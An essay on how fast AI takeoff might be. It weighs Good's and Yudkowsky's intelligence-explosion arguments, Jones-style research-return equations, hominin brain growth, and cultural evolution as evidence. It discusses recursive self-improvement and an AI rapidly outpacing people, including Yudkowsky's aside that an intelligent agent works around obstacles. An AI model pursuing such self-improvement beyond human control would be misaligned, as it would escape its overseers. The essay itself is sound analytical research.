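# Evolution, hardware, software and data compression as evidence about the speed of AI takeoff

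## What "returns to intelligence" means and why takeoff depends on it

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some forecasters expect economic growth to rise gradually during this period, giving people time to react, while others expect a jump within months or even days. Much of the disagreement is about returns to intelligence, meaning how much additional capability or output an additional unit of cognitive ability or cognitive work yields. If a slightly more able AI system can do much more research than its predecessor, and that research produces a still more able system, progress could speed up sharply. The process could gradually stop if the extra ability yields only a little extra progress.

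### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic form of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes every human being, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI, and that people would never need to invent anything else. He welcomed the prospect, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

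The premise that a machine could design a better one doesn't specify how much better. Suppose the first redesign adds ten points on some scale of ability, and every later redesign adds 80% of what the previous one added. The gains run 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and never total more than fifty points. If each redesign instead adds 110% of what the previous one added, the total grows without limit. Good's argument fits both cases. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), discusses this gap and quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on the premise that would fill it. This is the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), objects on the same ground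 to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of something it depends on, such as data, computing power or human judgement.

### Fizzle, steady growth and explosion

Yudkowsky explained the possible outcomes by analogy with the first human-made critical nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. Their reactor was a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's team raised k by adding bricks and then by pulling out a rod that absorbed neutrons. After each of the early pulls, the neutron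 level rose and then levelled off. At k = 1.0006 it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

The doubling was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late, when fission products decay. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of the reaction therefore depends on the delay between rounds as well as on k. The equivalent delay for AI is generation time, the time from one AI system to the successor it helped build.

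The comparison between uranium and minds only classifies the positions people hold. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy from one to the other, and he pointed out a large difference between them. An intelligent agent that meets an obstacle looks for a way around it, unlike bricks, which do not push a control rod back out.

Yudkowsky called the first of them the "fizzle", which corresponds to k below 1. The argument for it comes from computer science, where many search problems demand exponentially more computation for each equal step of improvement, so an amount of work w improves performance only by something like log(w). If the gain is reinvested as extra work, the next result is log(w + log(w)). With w at one million, the natural logarithm gives 13.8 in the first round, and the second round adds about 0.00001. In such a world, engineers could build an AI as able as the mathematician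 John von Neumann and then make millions of copies, but together they would accomplish only slightly more than a single copy, because earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had defended the fizzle seriously and at length, though he acknowledged that people who expect nothing to happen have little reason to write papers about it.

Steady growth, or "combustion", corresponds to k slightly above 1. Its supporters can point to the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for many decades while intelligent people kept reinvesting what they discovered. They expect AI systems to join that economy as additional workers, with no single system mattering much beside billions of people, and growth to shift to a faster rate over a period in which people could still respond. Yudkowsky attributed this view, roughly, to the economist Robin Hanson.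 Growth would still be much faster than today, since Hanson forecast a world economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year.

Yudkowsky defends the idea of an intelligence explosion. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in almost everything except their own brains, which they could not enlarge, speed up or rewire. An AI system could use its gains to do all three to itself, so he expects it to improve much faster than people have. It could also rewrite its software or rent more hardware without waiting for new chip factories, much as a nuclear pile can run on prompt neutrons without waiting for delayed ones. This argument shows that AI could reinvest in a way people could not, but not how large the returns would be. For that, Yudkowsky relies on the record of human evolution, where he finds no sign that each further gain in cognitive performance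 took exponentially more time.

### The research equation

A single number k lumps together two effects that pull against each other. Better AI supplies more research labour, and the remaining improvements get harder to find. The economist Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 that keeps the two apart, and Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent work applies it to AI:

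dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to more researchers working at once. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. Below 1, the gain is smaller because some researchers duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how fast further proportional improvements become harder to find as the technology advances.

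Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays fixed and β is above zero, this rate falls as A rises. Keeping it constant requires a growing workforce, and Cunningham and colleagues report that this is normal in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. For the growth rate to hold steady, L^λ must rise by the same factor as A^β, so each doubling of effort goes with λ/β doublings of A. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r. More generally, r is the number of doublings of a technology's quality that one doubling of cumulative research effort yields.

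Good's loop enters when AI systems do the research. Ord writes the workforce as L = CA, where C is the computing power available, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If C stays constant, labour is proportional to A, and substitution gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, which is the same as r > 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. If r = 1 it stays constant, and if r < 1 it falls. This fall is gentler than Yudkowsky's fizzle because A keeps rising, though more and more slowly in proportion to its size.

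If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, then r = 1.5. When A doubles, the AI workforce also doubles, and the extra labour multiplies the pace of research by 2^0.6, an increase of about 52%. But improvements become harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.4), a cut of about 24%. Together, these effects multiply the growth rate by 1.52 × 0.76, so it rises by about 15% per doubling of A. After ten doublings, A is about a thousand times higher and the growth rate has quadrupled. If λ stays the same but β is 0.8, then r = 0.75. The extra labour still adds 52%, but the harder search cuts the growth rate by 43%. The growth rate therefore falls by about 13% per doubling, reaching a quarter of its starting value after ten. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, all ten take just under six years in the first case and about twenty in the second.

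The ratio r determines only whether growth speeds up or slows down. How quickly this happens depends on the difference λ − β. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is again 1.5, but the growth rate only doubles over ten doublings of A. The value of r can also change. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for fields of AI research, but note that r must eventually drop below 1 because computation has physical limits. How much progress would happen before then is unknown.

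Notation differs between papers, which can confuse comparisons. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β rather than the ratio λ/β. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, writes the same exponent as γ. In the two worked examples, the exponent is 1.2 and 0.8, while the ratio is 1.5 and 0.75. Both quantities cross 1 when λ equals β, so they give the same result on whether progress accelerates. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, uses the ratio but writes φ for β.

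Taken literally, the example with r = 1.5 reaches infinity in less than eight years, because the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen, and he attributes part of the problem to the equation treating improvement as continuous, when it really comes in rounds. If the length of a round, or generation time, has a minimum, A can grow faster than any exponential but cannot become infinite by a fixed date, however much each round adds. In Ord's examples, a round takes seconds for redesigning the software around a model, months for improving training methods, and decades for replacing today's chip lithography. He expects the very short rounds to stop producing gains soon unless the rest of the system also improves.

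It is equally unclear what A should measure. In the substitution above, A measures efficiency, so the equation describes a growing number of equally able researchers, and Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". The equation leaves out the possibility that the researchers become smarter. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to weigh efficiency gains against new capabilities in one number. Measuring intelligence directly would raise another problem, because the shape of a curve depends on its units. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, which are logarithms of the odds of winning, so the same improvement in chess programs is linear in rating points and exponential in odds.

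### Two links in the chain

Writing labour as proportional to A also skips a step. More efficient software has to produce greater cognitive ability, or more minds of the same ability, before it can speed up research. Cunningham and colleagues model the steps separately, one from algorithmic efficiency to AI capability and another from capability to the pace of research. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of the two steps. In the worked examples the first step has a strength of exactly 1, so doubling efficiency doubles the effective workforce. If its strength were one half, doubling efficiency would add only about 41% to the workforce. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the growth rate would then fall by about 7% per doubling of efficiency instead of rising by 15%. Based on a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues judge that the loop in 2026 is still too weak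 to sustain acceleration without more people or more chips, though it appears to be strengthening.

Yudkowsky drew the same division in biology. A larger brain spreads through a population only if the extra tissue improves thinking and the better thinking leads to more surviving offspring. The second step can fail even when the first succeeds. Von Neumann, for example, was by reputation the cleverest person of his time and had one child. More generally, the first step is from resources to cognitive ability and the second is from cognitive ability to results. A historical case is evidence about takeoff only when both steps are known.

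That is hard because the record usually preserves only the two ends of the chain, such as research spending and transistor counts, with no measure of ability in between. A disappointing result may therefore reflect weakness in either link, and it applies to AI only if the same link would be weak there. Past gains also mostly did not feed back into the process that produced them. Better chips did power better tools for designing chips, as Chan and colleagues point out, but they did not improve the engineers' brains. Forecasting from such a record requires estimating how the curve would have looked if each gain had improved the people or processes that made the next one.

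People still turn to history because no AI system has yet run the whole loop without human researchers, so there is no direct record to consult. Psychological research gives some support for doing this. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping better by recalling when they finished last year than by picturing the errands ahead, and Hanson wants forecasts of AI to start from this "outside view". Yudkowsky replies with the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a regularity can break once the conditions behind it change. He also complains that everyone who takes the outside view picks a different reference class, the set of past events they expect the new one to resemble. His own list of precedents contains exponential, linear and nearly flat curves, and he concludes that no single law of growth covers them and that each has to be explained by its own causes. Seven cases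 follow: the growth of the human brain, the arrival of language and culture, evolution as a search process, Moore's law and the researchers behind it, chess programs and other classical software, training efficiency in AI, and data compression.

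## The growth of the human brain

People who expect a fast takeoff often point to the gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees. The two lineages separated only a few million years ago, and their brains have the same basic layout. The human brain is a few times larger, yet humans have built cities and spacecraft and chimpanzees have not. If modestly enlarging an ape's brain produced that gap, modestly enlarging an AI system might also greatly increase its abilities. Whether this follows depends on why the brain grew and how much of the human advantage came from its size.

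### Seven million years of skulls

Brains rarely fossilise, but skulls preserve the space they filled. Researchers measure that space by making a cast and seeing how much water it displaces, or by scanning the skull. The two methods occasionally disagree. For example, one skull from Java measured 870 ml by water and 959 ml by scan. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) lists average volumes for the hominins, the group that contains humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line. It gives an average of 405 ml for living chimpanzees.

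| Species | Approximate date | Mean volume | Multiple of chimpanzee mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years ago | 360–370 ml | 0.9 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years ago | 446 ml | 1.1 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2–1.5 million years ago | 609 ml | 1.5 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6–1.5 million years ago | 825 ml | 2.0 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3–0.1 million years ago | 959 ml | 2.4 |
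| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 years ago | 1,227 ml | 3.0 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000–40,000 years ago | 1,415 ml | 3.5 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Pleistocene | before about 12,000 years ago | 1,499 ml | 3.7 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | present | 1,330 ml | 3.3 |

Yudkowsky says human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. That is slightly too high for living people but about right for their late Pleistocene ancestors. The difference matters little to his argument, which depends only on the increase being far less than a hundredfold.

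The human brain grew unevenly. Hominin brains stayed close to ape size for the first few million years, and they did not grow noticeably when australopiths began making stone tools more than 2.6 million years ago. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils and found four phases. Brain size barely changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million years ago, levelled off until about 700,000 years ago, and then rose again until near the end of the Pleistocene. Volume doubled about every 1.7 million years on average over the whole series, but nearly all of the growth happened in the two rising phases, which together lasted about 1.2 million years.

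Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, combined 285 skulls with estimates of body mass and a thousand possible family trees. They found that brains grew relative to body size within each species, and faster in recent species than in early ones. Tattersall and colleagues had argued instead that most increases coincided with the arrival of new species. The dispute is hard to settle because specialists disagree about which skulls belong to which species, and some species have left only a handful of skulls; the average brain size for *Homo ergaster* comes from four. But neither Gingerich nor Püschel and colleagues found growth gradually slowing, as one might expect if every extra millilitre had been worth less than the one before.

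Two late species do not fit the trend. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago with a brain of around 500 ml. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 430 ml as recently as 100,000 to 50,000 years ago. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a review, nevertheless credits *Homo floresiensis* with sophisticated tools.

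### Why a better brain might shrink

Yudkowsky infers the returns to intelligence from the brain's energy use, which in humans is roughly 20% of the body's total. Cells use that energy as ATP, which can power any organ, so energy that goes to the brain is unavailable to the immune system. If a little more energy would lead to more surviving offspring when used by the immune system than by the brain, selection favours individuals whose bodies shift energy from the brain to the immune system. Each shift reduces the gain from the next one, so a species near equilibrium gets about the same benefit, measured in offspring, from the last unit of energy in every organ.

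Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19% of the body's energy. The saved energy could go to other organs, and the brain would shrink. This should happen if extra thinking no longer helps, as with a hunter who already outwits every deer, or if extra neurons no longer add much thinking because another part of the brain is the bottleneck. But if the improvement makes additional brain tissue more valuable, the brain grows and uses more energy in total. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on lighting overall.

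Yudkowsky concludes from the growth of hominin brains that larger brains brought significantly better cognition and that better cognition brought significantly more offspring, with no sharp fall in either return. He does not claim that brain growth shows how large these returns were. He also concludes that greater intelligence does not always require exponentially more hardware, since the brain of *Homo sapiens* is only a small multiple of the size of the *Australopithecus* brain. This supports his claim that an AI system need not wait for new chips.

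A small model makes the claim more exact. Let x be the amount of brain tissue, e its efficiency and c the cost of each unit. Suppose the benefit rises with the logarithm of effective size, so that fitness is

B ln(ex) − cx

where B is how much cognition matters to survival and reproduction. Fitness is highest at x = B/c. Efficiency drops out of the answer, so a more efficient brain stays exactly the same size. If returns diminish faster than a logarithm, the brain shrinks, and if they diminish more slowly, it grows. Had efficiency been the only thing that changed, the growth of hominin brains would therefore contradict the logarithmic returns behind the fizzle.

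Other things did change, however. If energy became easier to obtain, c fell, and the model predicts a larger brain even with logarithmic returns and no improvement in efficiency. Two sources suggest that this happened. Tattersall and colleagues report that most authorities consider stone tools a precondition for later brain growth because they improved the diet. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a study of neuron numbers across mammals, suggests that human ancestors overcame an energy limit that still restricts other primates. Each point offers a way to explain the growth without assuming good returns, though neither shows that returns were poor.

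B could have risen too. In a species whose members compete mainly by outwitting each other, a slight advantage can decide who has children. Yudkowsky acknowledges an extreme case, runaway sexual selection, in which everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even marginally cleverest, so the reward is out of proportion to the difference in ability. Small differences in ability do not bring such disproportionate rewards in scientific problems such as protein folding, so he accepts that part of the evolutionary return might not carry over to an AI system working on one. Püschel and colleagues consider their accelerating trend consistent with feedback between brain size and social life, culture, technology or language. Such feedback would have made a large brain more valuable even if neurons became no more efficient.

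The end of the growth is also ambiguous. Large heads make childbirth difficult, which could explain why no hominin evolved a brain three times the human size, even if such a brain would have been superintelligent. But Yudkowsky doubts that people are at this limit, because some have larger heads than average and their mothers survived, and because Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He takes this as a sign that selection for larger brains has been weak recently. On the averages in the table, Neanderthal brains were about 6% larger than those of living people and about 6% smaller than those of late Pleistocene *Homo sapiens*.

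Brain growth may even have reversed. The average for *Homo sapiens* falls from 1,499 to 1,330 ml, a drop of about 11%. (Tattersall and colleagues give 12.7%, which is the difference as a share of the modern volume.) They suggest that people switched to thinking in symbols, probably with the invention of language, and that this method gave better results with less tissue. If they are right, this switch was a real counterpart to the mutation in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, and it led to smaller brains. Yudkowsky notes in a footnote that returns may have levelled off recently and that a smaller brain need not be less intelligent. The symbolic explanation remains a conjecture, and the older average rests on only 29 skulls.

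The long plateaus raise the same difficulty over a much longer period. If growth shows that the benefits of extra brain tissue outweighed its drawbacks, then the 800,000 years without growth before *Homo heidelbergensis* suggest that they did not, at least for the hominins of that time. The fossil record gives evidence against a permanent collapse in returns, but it doesn't show that returns stayed high throughout.

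### The time each step took

Yudkowsky also argues from timing. If each further gain in cognition had required exponentially more evolution, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* might have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. Brain volumes show a similar pattern. Volume grew by a factor of about 1.8 from *Australopithecus afarensis* to the early African skulls in the *erectus* group, which took between 1.4 and 2.3 million years. It grew by about the same factor from those skulls to an Ethiopian *Homo sapiens* skull of about 160,000 years ago, which took roughly 1.4 million years.

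But brain volume is not the same as cognition, and Yudkowsky himself notes that these species are just named points in the fossil record, so equal intervals between them need not mark equal cognitive gains. He answers, without claiming much precision, that tools, campfires and the anatomy of speech seem to have advanced at a steady or slightly rising pace. The history of tools is less regular. A new style of toolmaking appeared between 1.78 and 1.6 million years ago, and Tattersall and colleagues find little sign of further conceptual advance, beyond better handaxes, until *Homo heidelbergensis*. Then throwing spears, tools with handles and built shelters all appear. A long pause followed by faster change doesn't fit steadily diminishing returns, but it isn't a smooth curve either.

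He also argues that if cognitive gains had become steadily harder, other species would have had time to catch up, and several would now share the top position, just as millions of species are poisonous and none dominates by having the best poison. Humans instead have no close rival. But the fossil record contains rivals for most of hominin history. Tattersall and colleagues find that brains grew independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*, and they think humans eliminated the other hominins. Since Neanderthals were still alive about 40,000 years ago, the absence of competitors today may reflect what happened between the species more than how hard intelligence was to evolve.

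A bigger problem is that years are a poor measure of how much selection took place. As hominins came to depend on their brains, competition among them would have depended more on cognition and less on traits such as physical strength. If selection for cognition became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*, two equal periods could contain very different amounts of that selection. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably intensified, but argues that this makes sharply diminishing returns unlikely.

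Part of his reason is that evolution has to build complex machinery in sequence. If mutation B helps only individuals who already have mutation A, then A must become common before selection favours B. Stronger selection can speed up each stage but cannot change their order. This may explain why the human brain still looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain after a few hundred thousand generations, with a bigger prefrontal cortex and no doubt many small adjustments, but no major new organ.

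He also uses a result from population genetics. A new mutation that raises its bearer's average number of offspring by a fraction s has about a 2s probability of spreading through the whole population. If it spreads, this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. With N = 10,000 and s = 1%, the probability is 2% and the spread takes about 1,800 generations, or about 46,000 years at 25 years per generation. With s = 0.1%, the probability falls to 0.2% and the spread takes about 460,000 years. If each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller advantage than the last, brain evolution would soon have almost stopped.

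This is a real constraint, but the s in the formula measures offspring, so small cognitive gains that greatly increased reproduction could have kept spreading. Rapid genetic change is not by itself evidence about brains. In *Our new paper on why human evolution accelerated*, Hawks attributes the recent speed-up in human genetic change to new pressures such as disease, farmed food and city life, and to larger populations that produced more useful mutations. Yudkowsky thinks only "a baroque interpretation" of the brain-size record could make it show diminishing returns. That seems too strong, given the plateaus and the uncertainty about selection, though the record counts against the extreme case in which each equal gain takes exponentially more effort.

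### A scaled-up primate brain

If evolution had only needed to make the brain bigger, it could have done so quickly. Gingerich estimates that average hominin brain size typically changed by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, close to the median that biologists measure for living species in the field. Most of these changes cancelled out. If they had all gone in the same direction, the whole increase of about 13 standard deviations would have taken fewer than a hundred generations. It took more than 120,000, so something else limited the pace. Yudkowsky believes it was mostly the slow improvement of the brain's algorithms, meaning the way its circuits process information. Other possible explanations are a larger brain's energy needs and its limited usefulness.

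Neuron counts have led neuroscientists to put more weight on size. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, the average human brain has 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer responsible for much of perception, planning and language. But Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the evidence supports only a range of 61 to 99 billion for the whole brain, and three studies of the cortex give averages between 10 and 21 billion. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, another review, humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans.

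Many of these counts come from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues, who found that different orders of mammals follow different rules as their brains grow. Primates pack more neurons into a given volume, so they can add neurons without the brain becoming impossibly large. The human brain follows the primate rules closely and stands out only in its total number of neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons and the expected balance between the cortex and the rest of the brain.

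Herculano-Houzel suggests that human cognitive abilities may simply reflect the brain's total number of neurons. If so, primates went from ape-level to human-level cognition with about three times as many of the same parts, arranged in much the same way. That would lend some support to the expectation that larger AI models will become much more capable, and AI developers can triple the size of a model far faster than evolution tripled a brain. But the scaling rules describe how many cells there are and where, not how they connect or what they compute, so changes in wiring could still account for much of the difference between ape and human cognition, as Yudkowsky believes.

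Ranking animals by neuron count extends the comparison beyond apes. A honeybee has about a million neurons, a frog about 16 million, a dog about two billion and a chimpanzee about 28 billion. Animals with more neurons generally behave more flexibly, and some forecasters use this ranking as a rough guide to what each tenfold increase in computing power might bring. But nobody has a common scale for the abilities of bees and dogs, and the animals also differ in senses, bodies and ways of life.

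The African elephant does not fit the ranking. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons, three times the human total. But 251 billion of these, or 97.5%, are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. That leaves about six billion for the rest of the brain, less than half the number in the human cortex alone. The researchers suggest that the elephant's unusual number may reflect specialised sensing and movement. The comparison suggests that counting an AI model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, can mislead when two models have different designs or learned different tasks. It does not show that enlarging a single design fails to help.

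Differences among people are even weaker evidence for the power of size alone. Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ, which childhood nutrition and disease could partly explain. Some people have brains 25% larger than average and are not superintelligent. John von Neumann did far more than twice the normal scientific work without having a brain twice the normal size. A small increase in brain size therefore does not guarantee a leap in ability, while differences in how brains are organised can matter a great deal.

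Brain size and organisation may also reinforce each other. A better algorithm helps a larger brain more, just as an innovation that costs a million dollars and improves everything a company does by 1% would enrich a large firm but ruin a small one. Yudkowsky thinks this feedback could have helped drive hominin evolution. It could also mean that adding enough computing power to an existing AI design raises k from below 1 to above 1, so that self-improvement sustains itself. He sees no way to estimate how likely that is. He also sees no point in using a fixed threshold of computing power to predict when advanced AI will arrive, because every new algorithm changes what a given computer can do.

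### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offers a different explanation of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which Richard Ngo quotes and examines in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees mainly for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Because selection for these abilities had always been weak, small changes might have improved them greatly. When conditions changed and the abilities became advantageous, they could improve very quickly. The sudden advance would then reflect a change in what evolution was selecting for, rather than a threshold in intelligence.

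Evolution also cannot plan ahead. Passing knowledge to the next generation is enormously valuable to a group over thousands of years, but the individual who does it may barely benefit, and selection acts mainly on individuals. AI developers select for usefulness from the start, so Christiano expects it to rise fairly smoothly, without a jump like the one from ape to human. He still expects a much faster takeoff than most people outside the debate do.

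The fossils fit part of this account. Brains stayed near ape size for millions of years and then began to grow, as they might have if selection had changed direction. But the fossils cannot confirm the account, because the same pattern would appear if energy had become easier to obtain.

Ngo finds the argument plausible but far from fully convincing. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He considers three explanations for why other species lack advanced cultural skills. He gives 45% to Christiano's, that selection did not directly favour these skills, 40% to their being of little use until an animal's general and social abilities approach the human level, and 15% to their being too complex to evolve before then. Either of the last two would bring back something like a threshold, because an ability could suddenly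 become useful or attainable once others were in place. Ngo stresses that all these numbers are very rough.

He also doubts that AI developers will avoid evolution's oversights, giving only a 30% chance that they will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of early versions. If computing power keeps growing while people overlook an idea, the idea may have a larger effect when they find it than it would have had earlier. Developers may also be unable to train directly for the abilities they want, so they may train a system on tasks that are easy to measure and hope for broader skills, as Ngo says happened with the language model GPT-3.

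A commenter in the discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* objects that Ngo treats evolution as though it had been selecting for culture and done it badly. The commenter gives the example of a physics student who needs abstract algebra for a research problem and may learn it very fast, thanks to years of related work. The student's algebra jumps while their physics improves steadily, because physics was the goal all along. On this view, AI development would resemble evolution only if developers were selecting for something other than intelligence, and human carelessness is not enough to make the two alike. If people bred monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation, the commenter would expect a much smoother rise than in human history, while Ngo leans slightly towards another abrupt one.

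Christiano's reply weakens the inference from a sudden human advance to a sudden AI advance, but the human case still suggests that AI developers who train for one kind of usefulness could get others they did not aim for. Natural selection never rewarded nuclear physics or algebra, yet brains that evolved for other purposes can do both. General abilities can therefore appear as by-products of selection for something narrower.

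Brain growth also does not match the timing of human advances. Two Moroccan skulls from about 300,000 years ago already measured 1,375 and 1,467 ml, at least as large as the average today. Tattersall and colleagues place the first evidence of symbolic thought at around 100,000 years ago, and farming, writing and industry came later still. By then the average brain had stopped growing or begun to shrink, so continued brain growth did not produce the most dramatic gains in human power.

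## Language and culture as a one-time gain

Language and culture are the obvious candidates to explain the human advances that brain growth cannot. Both may be one-time gains. A species that already has language, for example, cannot acquire it again. If most of the gap between chimpanzees and modern humans came from such a gain, that gap is a poor guide to how far AI systems might pull ahead of people.

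### Sharing out the credit

Humans reached the Moon, but they are also far more numerous than chimpanzees and far better at communicating. Yudkowsky compares dividing the credit among these causes to explaining why an investment portfolio returned 20% last year. The more the stocks earned, the less the bonds can have contributed. Likewise, the more of the Moon landing we attribute to large populations or writing, the less we can attribute to larger brains and better mental algorithms.

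The comparison fails when the factors depend on each other. An imagined objector in Yudkowsky's paper doubts that chimpanzees with a device for copying skills directly from one to another would understand linear algebra even after a million years. Suppose achievement is the product of individual ability and shared knowledge, and each rose tenfold. Achievement then rose a hundredfold, and undoing either increase would remove 90% of it. The two shares add up to 180%, so no single division of the credit is correct.

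Psychologists can compare individuals before culture has had much time to influence them. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical tasks, such as following a hidden reward or comparing quantities, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got about 74% right and the apes roughly half that. The early difference was therefore mainly in learning from others, although the human experimenters may have put the apes at a disadvantage, and children's physical reasoning keeps improving for years.

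### Knowledge that outlives its inventors

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their success mostly to techniques that no individual could have worked out alone. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), he modelled a population in which every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few turn out better through luck or insight. Average skill then changes in each generation by

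−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α measures how much skill a typical copy loses, β how widely the copies vary, and N is the number of learners. Skill rises only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). A craft with α/β = 7 can survive in a group of about 620 people, while a harder one with α/β = 9 needs about 4,500. Because N enters as a logarithm, each doubling of the population speeds up improvement by the same fixed amount.

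Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas separated from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived, and their toolkit was among the simplest that outsiders had recorded. They made no bone tools and caught no scaled fish, though archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains in older deposits on the island. Henrich concluded that the population was too small to preserve difficult skills.

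Other anthropologists dispute this. Dwight Read replied that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on the risks of their environment than on population size, so Tasmanians may have dropped tools they had little use for. In *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues rejected the assumption that everyone copies the best practitioner and found the supporting evidence weak.

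The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland stopped making kayaks and bows after an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older members, and started again after Inuit from Baffin Island joined them in the 1860s. This loss is harder to explain as a sensible choice. A laboratory experiment in *Sociality Influences Cultural Complexity* (Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, 2014) also supports part of Henrich's account. Volunteers learned an image-editing task and left advice for the next "generation". Over ten generations, performance improved when each learner could draw on five predecessors, but not when each had only one.

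This evidence shows that people with the same kind of brain can have very different technology, though it doesn't give a percentage for culture's share. It also suggests that AI systems would start with α close to zero, because copying a trained model's file loses nothing. Even a small group of copies could keep all its skills.

### A step that nobody can take twice

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, describes symbolic language and cumulative technology as steps from zero to one. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, he notes, and apparently beat them at some maze games, but they have no physics at all. Humans already predict planetary motion very accurately, so a more intelligent successor could only refine the predictions. Biologists can likewise discover natural selection only once. Many animals use tools, but only humans keep improving the tools their ancestors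 made. Vinding regards further gains, such as harvesting more energy or building larger libraries, as differences of quantity.

Vinding also points out that the leap was gradual. Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn mathematics as people today, but nobody around them could teach it. Language helped people build technology, and tools such as books and telescopes then improved their knowledge, which led to better technology. He calls this recursive self-improvement, carried out by networks of people over thousands of years. Because so much of this improvement happened between brains, he thinks it unlikely that improving one machine's "brain" would let that machine suddenly overtake the world.

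His argument is stronger on comprehension than on speed. People may well be able to understand a future AI system in general terms, which chimpanzees cannot do with people, even if it does a century of engineering in a year. A difference can be very large even if it is only one of quantity. An AI system would also begin with access to the accumulated knowledge that early humans lacked, so it would not have to repeat their slow start.

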